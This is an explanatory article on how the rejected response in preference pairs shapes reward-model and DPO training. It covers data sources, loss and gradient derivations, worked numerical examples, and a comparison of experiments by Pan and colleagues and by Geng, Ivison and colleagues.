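# How errors in the rejected response distort what preference training teaches

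## Preference pairs and how the rejected response enters the update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then to imitate good answers. Most then add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

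Language models are commonly trained on such pairs in two ways. The first is to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the second, DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods learn from the difference between the two responses, so the update depends on the rejected response as much as on the preferred one.

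*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes preference data as the product of a source of prompts, a generator for each of the two responses, and a judge. The developer specifies the prompts and generators, and the judge's verdicts depend on the setting in which the developer collects them. Each verdict is a single bit, so a rejected response that is longer, ruder and wrong about a date gets the same label as one that is only wrong about the date. Training has to work from every difference between the two responses, and the developer largely determines those differences by choosing where the rejected responses come from.

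### Where rejected responses come from

Preference pairs classically come from human ranking. Developers sample two responses from a model and ask people, or now often another language model, which is better. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) separates on-policy pairs, which the model in training generates, from off-policy pairs, which come from a fixed data set. On-policy rejected responses contain that model's own mistakes, and the chosen response will often contain some of them too because it comes from the same model. Judging adds further errors, since length and formatting can sway a language model acting as judge, as *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mentions variants such as picking the best or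 worst of several samples and having annotators rewrite or edit a response. The two responses in an edited pair differ only where the annotator made changes.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can build preference pairs without a judge. The model writes many solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and solutions with wrong answers become the rejected responses. This check is objective and easy to run, but it covers only the final answer. A rejected solution may contain nine sound steps and one error, and a chosen solution may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that a rejected response is seldom entirely wrong, yet DPO penalizes its correct intermediate calculations too. They also describe an earlier remedy, Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step and contrasts a correct and an incorrect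 continuation of the correct steps before it. This avoids penalizing the sound steps, but it requires a person or a strong model to locate the error, and new continuations have to be sampled.

A third source is a weaker model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed taking the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, with size alone deciding the label. The smaller model makes more mistakes, as intended, but it also writes differently. When Curci and colleagues rebuilt a DPO data set this way with two Qwen3 models, of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters, compared with 55% of pairs in the original data set, which drew on many models and a judge. Two Olmo 2 models of different sizes showed no such gap in length.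 But for two of the model pairs that Curci and colleagues examined, a simple classifier that saw only formatting marks such as bold type separated chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems with scores of 83% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Size is also an imperfect label, because on some prompts the smaller model gives the better answer and the pair's labels are reversed (label noise).

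Current practice mixes these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of language models, reports combining pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs labelled by model size, because each kind improved different abilities. The first attempt to improve the judged pairs used stronger models to write the responses, but it brought no gain over the older data. The paper suggests that the responses had become uniformly too good, leaving no meaningful contrast between chosen and rejected. The responses also differed in length, with the chosen one longer by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs of either kind.

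Finally, a developer can take a correct response and damage it on purpose. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, did this for models that extract structured records from patients' messages and scientific text. They first counted which labels their model confused with which on held-out data. Then they made one change to a correct output, by swapping a label for one that the model tended to confuse with it, deleting a record, inserting a spurious one, or altering a link between records. Such pairs made up 60% of the data, and the rest came from ambiguities that experts had flagged during annotation. The developer knows exactly what is wrong with a response corrupted this way, and the two responses in the pair are otherwise nearly identical. But the method can only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of or measured.

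### The loss for reward models

To train a reward model on pairs, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y. The formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

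Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, m. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula makes an assumption about preferences that actual judges may not satisfy. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the formula implies that A beats C with probability of about 0.778.

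The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled outcome:

L = −log σ(m)

The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the rejected response's. It depends only on this difference, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the loss.

Training adjusts the parameters of the reward model, written θ, in small steps that lower the loss. With a step size η, one step on one pair is

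θ ← θ + η · σ(−m) · [ ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ]

∇r is the gradient of the score, the direction of parameter change that raises the score fastest. The chosen response's gradient enters with a plus sign and the rejected response's with a minus sign, so the step moves the parameters towards what raises the chosen score and away from what raises the rejected score. Both gradients have the same weight, σ(−m), which is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong order. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, where the pair barely changes the parameters. At a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, the weight is 0.88.

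This expression accounts for how bad the rejected response is only through the scores that the model itself assigns. Dangerous advice and a clumsy sentence get equal weight as rejected responses if their current margins are equal.

### A worked example

The effect is easiest to see in a reward model simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the response and w is the list of weights to learn. The gradient of such a score with respect to w is just φ. The step becomes

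w ← w + η · σ(−m) · [ φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ]

and is therefore proportional to the difference between the two feature lists. Whatever the responses have in common drops out.

This example uses three features: whether the final answer is correct (1 or 0), the length in hundreds of words, and whether the response contains a false claim F (1 or 0). The chosen response is correct, is 200 words long and contains F. The rejected response is incorrect, is 400 words long and also contains F. All weights start at zero, so the margin m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. The step size is 1.

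| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length (hundreds of words) | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Contains false claim F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new margin on this pair is 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 2.5, and 2.0 of that comes from length. The model has learned "shorter" more strongly than "correct". It scores a correct response of 400 words at −3.5 and an incorrect one of 200 words at −2, so it ranks the incorrect one higher. Repeating the step on the same pair does not help, because the difference between the feature lists never changes. The second step adds about 0.08 to the first weight and subtracts about 0.15 from the second, in the same proportion as before.

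The model has learned nothing about the false claim F, so two responses that differ only in F get the same score. To teach it that F is bad, the developer needs a pair in which only the rejected response contains F. To correct for length, the developer can add a second pair in which the correct response is longer by the same 200 words, and take a single step on the sum of the two losses. The length terms cancel and the weights become (1, 0, 0). An irrelevant difference does no harm on average if it occurs equally often in each direction, but this condition isn't met when 82% of the chosen responses are longer.

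This arithmetic depends on the units. If length were measured in thousands of words instead of hundreds, the difference would be −0.2, the new weight −0.1, and the contribution of length to the margin only 0.02. A real reward model has no hand-picked units, but its internal features vary in size, and a feature that varies a lot between responses will tend to dominate in the same way.

In most reward models, a neural network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and a final linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. If only the final layer learns, the change is proportional to the inner product of that response's representation with h(y⁺) − h(y⁻). The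 inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The rule from the example therefore still applies, with the network's own features in place of the three invented ones. However, F may cancel only partly, because a network may represent the same false claim differently in two texts.

### What DPO does differently

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the score. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model in training gives to the whole response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The DPO score is

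r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

A response scores above zero if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. The positive number β sets how many points a given change in probability is worth. Putting this score into the loss gives

L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log [ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

with the gradient

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

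As before, the gradient terms for the chosen and rejected responses have opposite signs and are multiplied by a common weight. The reference model never changes, so it has no gradient and affects only the margin. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair.

In reward-model training, the gradient changes only how the model grades text, whereas in DPO it changes the probabilities with which the model writes text. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the DPO gradient token by token. This gradient applies the same multiplier to every token of both responses, so a wrong digit gets the same multiplier as the comma after it.

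Tokens with the same multiplier can still affect the update by different amounts. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the size of a token's gradient, measured at the model's output layer, is 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.99 contributes 0.02, and one with probability 0.1 contributes 1.8. The penalty on a rejected response therefore falls mostly on its less probable tokens, which may or may not be the mistakes. Whole responses can also be affected unequally. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) mentions earlier work in which DPO's gradients favour lowering the probability of the rejected response over raising that of the chosen one. This is compatible with equal weights because the weights apply to log-probabilities. The same change in log-probability takes a smaller change in probability when the probability is already small,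 so the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable response, which is usually the rejected one as training goes on.

The rejected response also affects the chosen one directly, since both depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculated the change in the log-probability of the chosen response after one small step. Writing g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, it is approximately

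Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

The first term in the brackets is the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, and it always raises that response's probability. The second is the inner product of the two gradients, through which the rejected response affects the change. If the two gradients affect unrelated parameters, this term is near zero and the chosen response becomes more probable. If they affect the same parameters, pushing down the rejected response reduces the chosen response's gain and can even make the chosen response less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

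DPO also generalizes from mistakes differently than reward models do. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and used the agreeing ones as chosen. They started from four small language models and trained each one both as a reward model with a linear final layer and to produce DPO-style scores. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the reward models were still right every time, but the DPO-style scores were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of one word in a given context lowers the probability of other words that would fit there, including synonyms. With only eight hand-written responses, the test is close to a worst case for DPO. The weakness was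 milder on ordinary preference data, and the DPO-style scores did as well as the reward models or better on data from a different subject area. Still, the test suggests that when a rejected response contains a false claim, a model trained with DPO learns something closer to using that wording less often in that context than to treating the claim as false.

### Identical openings and repeated mistakes

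In the worked example, the false claim F cancelled because it was in both responses. Under DPO, the corresponding result holds only for the text before the first point at which the two responses differ. Fodeh and colleagues show that each token in this shared opening has the same gradient in both responses, because it follows the same preceding text. The gradient enters the update once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel exactly. The pair therefore doesn't correct a mistake in the shared opening or support a correct but shaky step there. The probability of either can still drift, because later tokens use the same parameters.

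Words shared by both responses are guaranteed to cancel only before the first difference. Suppose the prompt asks how far a train travels in two and a half hours at 60 km/h. The chosen response is "The train covers 150 km, which is 240 miles" and the rejected one is "The train covers 130 km, which is 240 miles". The chosen response gives the right distance, but the conversion is wrong in both (150 km is about 93 miles). The words "The train covers" cancel. The token "240" does not cancel exactly, because it follows "150 km" in one response and "130 km" in the other. DPO raises the probability of "240 miles" after the correct distance and lowers it after the incorrect one. If training goes well, the model will usually write the correct distance, so this pair may teach it the false conversion in the context where it will use it. The size of the effect depends on how differently the network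 represents the two contexts. If the representations are nearly the same, the increase and decrease nearly cancel.

The upward and downward pushes on a shared opening cancel exactly only in plain DPO. Many developers, including Curci and colleagues, now use a version that divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each token in the shared opening is pushed up with weight 1/100 and down with weight 1/200, which leaves half of the upward push.

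Some experimental evidence suggests that shared tokens matter in practice. *TD-DPO* (2026) presents a variant of DPO for dialogue in autism therapy that weights the tokens two responses share separately from those that differ. Setting the weight of all shared tokens to zero on both sides lowered the score on a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 92.31 to 87.91, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive. If shared tokens always cancelled, removing them from both sides of a plain DPO loss would change nothing. However, the experiment compared zero weights with the variant's own weighting, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about plain DPO.

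Which mistakes a pair can teach thus depends on what differs between its two responses, and under DPO also on where in the text they part. Researchers have run experiments on seven kinds of pair in which this matters:

- Rejected responses of varying quality: the chosen response stays fixed while the rejected one ranges from nearly as good to hopeless.
- Pairs that are too alike: both responses pull on almost the same parameters, as with "No" and "Never".
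- Wrong responses that are mostly right: one slip spoils a solution, and the penalty falls on the sound steps as well.
- Two wrong responses: the chosen response contains mistakes too, only fewer or smaller ones.
- Plausible against obvious mistakes: the rejected response is either a near-miss or an error that anyone would catch.
- Irrelevant differences: length or format goes along with the label, as length did in the worked example.
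- Correct responses marked as rejected: the minus sign lands on the better answer.

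## Changing the quality of the rejected response: two experiments that disagree

The simplest way to test how much the rejected response matters is to keep the chosen response fixed, make the rejected one better or worse, and train a model on each version. Pan and colleagues did this and concluded that the quality of the rejected response matters little, because DPO works mainly by pulling the model towards good chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which appeared in the same year, reports that models improved even when the chosen responses were no better than their own, as long as the rejected responses were worse. The main experiments in both papers started from the same model, so the choice of starting model can't explain the disagreement.

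### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues started with Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not had any preference training. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set, and 4,603 prompts from a smaller one, Open Assistant 2. They scored every response with a reward model and used the scores to sort the five responses to each prompt into tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. Each training run used plain DPO, with β at 0.1, on one combination of tiers.

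Their main measure was length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the trained model's win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. They also used four tests with fixed answers or checkable instructions: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the UltraFeedback results. The gap is the difference between the two tiers' average reward-model scores, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other four tests.

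| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response clearly matters more than that of the rejected one. Scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when the best response was always chosen and only the rejected tier changed. They rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen tier improved, with the worst response always rejected.

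The second comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the chosen response, because the gap grows along with the chosen tier. Two rows with similar gaps make a fairer comparison. Best over low, with a gap of 3.97, scores 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2, while low over worst, with a gap of 3.64, scores 25.8. Chosen quality therefore still matters when the gaps are similar. The rejected tier matters too, since on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose at every step as the rejected response got worse.

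On the other four tests, improving the chosen response from low to best added 2.9 points to the average, and worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.2. Training on high-over-worst pairs even gave better results than training on best-over-high pairs, although the chosen responses were poorer. So most of the asymmetry on UltraFeedback comes from AlpacaEval 2. The Open Assistant results fit the original conclusion better, because the same two changes added 2.4 and 0.3 points.

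Pan and colleagues also tried to separate chosen quality from the gap directly. They built four UltraFeedback data sets, with high or low chosen quality and a large or small gap. At a similar gap, higher-quality chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. They then kept the chosen responses of one data set and swapped in the rejected responses of another. In one swap, narrowing the gap from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the score from 33.0 to 31.6. In the other, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it from 28.4 to 29.2. These swaps are the strongest evidence on their side, since only the rejected responses change. But each swap replaces one mixture of rejected responses with another that has a different average score, and the two mixtures may contain much the same kinds of mistake.

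### When the rejected responses come from the model itself

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and had the model being trained write the rejected ones. They proved that this procedure, a form of online DPO, is close to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the chosen responses.

The proof rests on a property of probabilities. A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. If one samples responses from the model and averages the gradients of their log-probabilities, the result is exactly zero. While margins are small, the weight σ(−m) in the DPO update is close to 0.5 for every pair, so the gradients of the rejected responses cancel out on average. What remains is a push towards the chosen responses and a weak pull back towards the reference model:

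∇L ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ imitation loss + (β/2) · distance from the reference model ]

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As margins grow, the weights differ between pairs and the rejected responses start to matter again.

The results matched this prediction. With UltraFeedback data, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. With Open Assistant data, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The differences were small on the other tests too, though online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons.

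This result does not carry over to rejected responses from other sources. Ordinary DPO, with the best tier chosen and the worst tier rejected, used the same chosen responses as the fine-tuning run and did better on all five UltraFeedback tests. It scored 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA. The rejected responses helped, though they may not account for the whole gain because the two methods used different learning rates.

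### Three responses and two sets of mistakes

A more general theorem from Pan and colleagues gives the model that DPO would reach if it minimized its loss completely. For a given prompt, let c(y) be how often response y appears as the chosen response and d(y) how often it appears as the rejected one. If the chosen and rejected responses come from independent draws, then

π(y|x) ∝ [ c(y) / d(y) ]^(1/β) · π₀(y|x)

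The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every response and rescale the results to add up to 1.

The formula can be derived by comparing any two responses, a and b. In the data, a is chosen over b with frequency c(a) · d(b), and b is chosen over a with frequency c(b) · d(a). The odds that a is chosen are the ratio of these frequencies, which equals c(a)/d(a) divided by c(b)/d(b). The loss is lowest when the model's odds match the odds in the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two responses' scores, so the score of each response must be log[ c(y)/d(y) ] plus a constant. In DPO the score is also β · log(π/π₀), so setting the two expressions equal and solving for π gives the formula.

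The rejected frequencies enter the formula as directly as the chosen ones, and their effect depends on which mistakes the rejected responses contain. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: the right answer, an answer with a small slip, and gibberish. The reference model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the slip 50% and gibberish 10%. The chosen responses are right in 70% of pairs, contain the slip in 20% and are gibberish in 10%. With β set to 1, we can compare two sets of rejected responses, set A with mostly slips and set B with mostly gibberish.

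| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected, set A | Trained on A | Rejected, set B | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 92.6% | 0.1 | 84.5% |
| Slip | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.1% | 0.2 | 15.1% |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.7 | 0.4% |

With set A, the value for the slip is (0.2/0.8) × 0.5 = 0.125. The right answer gets (0.7/0.1) × 0.4 = 2.8 and gibberish gets 0.1. The three add up to 3.025, so the slip's share is about 4%. With set B, the slip appears as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, so its value stays at 0.5 and its share is about 15%.

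If a grader gives a right answer 1 point, a slip half a point and gibberish nothing, the chosen responses average 0.8, set A 0.5 and set B 0.2. The gap between chosen and rejected responses is twice as large with set B, yet the model trained on it gives the right answer less often. Training on set B mostly discourages gibberish, which the reference model seldom produced, and does nothing to reduce the slip, which the reference model produced half the time. The kind of error in the rejected response therefore matters wherever the reference model makes that error.

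The choice of rejected set matters less when the chosen responses are nearly free of the error. If the chosen responses were right 98% of the time, with 1% slips and 1% gibberish, the slip would end up at 0.2% with set A and 0.6% with set B. Pan and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the quality of the rejected responses had little effect in their experiments: two very different sets of rejected responses can lead to similar models if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. A small β also hides the difference. At 0.1, the value they used, the exponent is 10, and at the exact optimum the right answer gets almost all the probability with either set. Real training stops far short of the optimum, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

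The tiers in their experiments can't reveal an effect of this kind, because two rejected responses in the same tier may have nothing in common but their score. Another result hints at such an effect. When the team replaced a tenth of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included a response from the starting model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average score of the chosen responses stayed the same. This gain is larger than the whole range of results across the rejected tiers. We would expect the model's own mistakes to help in this way, but the procedure used the model's response as the chosen one whenever it outscored the original, so some of the gain may have come from those pairs.

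*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the formula also has a limit, because the loss determines only the relative probabilities of responses that occur in the data. The model can assign any probabilities to other responses without changing the loss. A real data set contains only a handful of responses to each prompt, so it leaves out almost everything a model could write.

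In a related theorem, Pan and colleagues show that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data. But they assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas in a neural network the responses share parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair for one step, the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed, but that of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one rose noticeably. Whether a model can become better than its chosen responses depends on this kind of spillover. Pan and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a model to improve much beyond those responses.

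### Learning from responses worse than one's own

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports a direct test of that expectation. Geng, Ivison and colleagues chose a form of quality they could count, the number of bold headings in a response. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer prompts with an exact number of bold headings, and checked the counts automatically. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts, which asked for bold sections without giving a number.

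| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote about six headings, so training it to imitate responses with three made it write fewer. Training it to prefer three headings to two made it write 81. In the paper's example, the model trained this way turned nearly every word into a separate heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to about one, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged from the original six, so the difference within the pairs caused the effect.

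The linear reward model from the earlier example accounts for this. Each pair differs by one heading, and training raises the weight on the number of headings. The data don't indicate that three is the right number, so a response with 80 headings scores higher than one with three. In a language model, raising the probability of starting a heading in one place probably raises it elsewhere too. The data contained no answers with 81 headings, so the test is a clear case of spillover to responses outside the data.

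It is also an extreme case. The number of headings is easy to recognize and has no natural upper limit, and the researchers picked the best of several training settings. Overshooting also isn't unique to preference training, since training a model to imitate responses with nine headings produced almost 25. And more headings made the answers worse by any ordinary standard. The test shows that when chosen and rejected responses differ consistently, a model can carry that difference far beyond the chosen responses, which is useful only if the developer wants more of it.

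General quality is harder to extrapolate. In a second test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts and was trained with its own answers as the chosen responses, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. The rejected responses came from the weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. With chosen and rejected swapped, DPO lowered it to 63.2.

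The gain of 0.4 points is small enough that it might disappear with a different random seed. The reversed control makes the result credible, because training on the same texts with opposite labels moved the average the other way. The test is also close to online DPO with the roles swapped. In online DPO, the model wrote the rejected responses, whose effects cancelled on average, so the training signal came from the chosen ones. In this test the model wrote the chosen responses, so by the same reasoning most of the signal should come from the rejected ones. The cancellation is only approximate here, because the model gave its most likely continuation at each step instead of sampling at random.

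### A recipe without strong models

The practical claim concerns the training of Tulu 3, the finished version of the model Pan's team also started from. Its developers had built preference data for 271,000 prompts, using responses from models of up to about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged those responses, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge. GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data.

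DPO on the pairs from two small models raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The difference of 0.4 means little because both teams reported the best of several random seeds, but the small-model pairs at least matched the more expensive original data. Other pairs of small models also helped, and choosing Llama 3B's responses over Llama 1B's raised the average to 61.1.

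The label "weak" only partly fits Qwen 2.5 3B. It averaged 57.5, about the same as the model in training, but scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 might be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval gives better evidence of extrapolation, because Qwen scored 64.0, below the starting model's 71.3, and training still raised that model's score to 78.6. Similarly, Llama 3B was slightly behind the starting model on GSM8K, at 75.7 against 76.0, yet training the model to prefer Llama 3B's responses over Llama 1B's raised its score to 81.5.

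A gap that is positive on average can still be negative for a particular skill. On six safety tests, the average fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the Qwen pairs, mostly because the model became easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The researchers suspect that the gap was negative here, since Qwen 3B was easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B on several tests. The original Tulu 3 data also lowered the average, to 87.3, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

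### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

To find out what made the recipe work, Geng and colleagues trained the same starting model on each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair always supplied the chosen response. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and the gap for each pair was the difference between the two models' average scores. Performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

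Improving the chosen responses also added little past a threshold, which was roughly the strength of the model in training. Responses from Qwen 1.5B, which was 11.4 points weaker than the starting model on the benchmark average, gave smaller gains than their gap would predict. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

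Training made the model worse in two pairings, where the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B model and the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during these runs. The researchers suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, pushing down the rejected one also suppresses good behaviour.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that reason at length before answering. They took all rejected solutions from one 3-billion-parameter model and chosen solutions from models of increasing ability, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its mathematics scores hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions, but its science and programming scores improved steadily as that model got stronger. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions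 also widened. On a five-point scale of how well each step followed from the last, the chosen solutions' judged advantage grew from 0.96 points to 2.08. Because chosen quality and the gap rose together, as they did when Pan's team rejected the worst response, the experiment can't separate their effects.

One of their comparisons does bear on how good the chosen response has to be. DPO with a 7B model's solutions preferred over the 3B model's worked about as well as DPO on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right and written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model's solutions made the trained model worse.

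### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

The theory in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* concerns a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and an ideal one, θ*. Two teachers, θc and θr, label each input. The student learns to prefer the label from θc, the better teacher, to the one from θr.

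The two labels cancel when the teachers agree on an input, so the student learns only from inputs where they disagree, moving towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, each step points along θc − θr, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Since θc is closer in direction to θ* than θr is, this difference has a positive component along θ*, however poor both teachers are.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which point away from θ*. These errors do the most harm when they coincide with errors the student already has. But in a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles, so they seldom reinforce each other. The researchers proved that under these conditions most pairs of teachers improve the student. For example, if the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such pairs improve the student when the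 space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

A four-dimensional example shows how this works. Let θ* be (1, 0, 0, 0) and let the student be (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), which has an accuracy of 79.5%. The better teacher is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), with an accuracy of 70.5%, and the worse one is (0, 0, 1, 0), with an accuracy of 50%, the same as chance. The better teacher minus the worse one is (0.6, 0.8, −1, 0). Adding 0.2 times this difference to the student gives (0.92, 0.16, −0.2, 0.6) and raises its accuracy to 80.4%. Adding 0.5 times the difference instead brings in too much of the teachers' errors, and accuracy drops to 78.6%, below where it started.

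The proof explains both how a student can outperform its teachers and why its training has to stop in time. Its assumption about errors is the weak point when it is applied to language models, which learn from overlapping text and often make the same mistakes. A mistake that both teachers make cancels in the difference, much as the shared false claim did in the linear reward model. But the student also learns any habit that the better teacher has and the worse one lacks, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

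### Where the two conclusions conflict

The two groups agree on more than their summaries suggest. Both found that very poor chosen responses limit the gains, and that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses helps little once it is large enough. They disagree about what happens when the chosen responses are already as good as the model's own. Improving the chosen responses further should keep producing better models on Pan's account, whereas Geng's implies that the gains should level off.

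The experiments may disagree partly because they covered different ranges of response quality. Most responses in the original UltraFeedback data came from models released in 2023 or earlier, many of them much weaker than Tulu-3-8B-SFT. If the lower tiers in Pan's experiment were worse than the starting model's responses, the steep rise from low to best could reflect quality approaching Geng's threshold. The gaps between chosen and rejected responses may also have been so large already that changing them mattered little, which would explain why changing the rejected tier had so little effect. Nobody can check this from the published averages alone, because one group measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's five-point scale.

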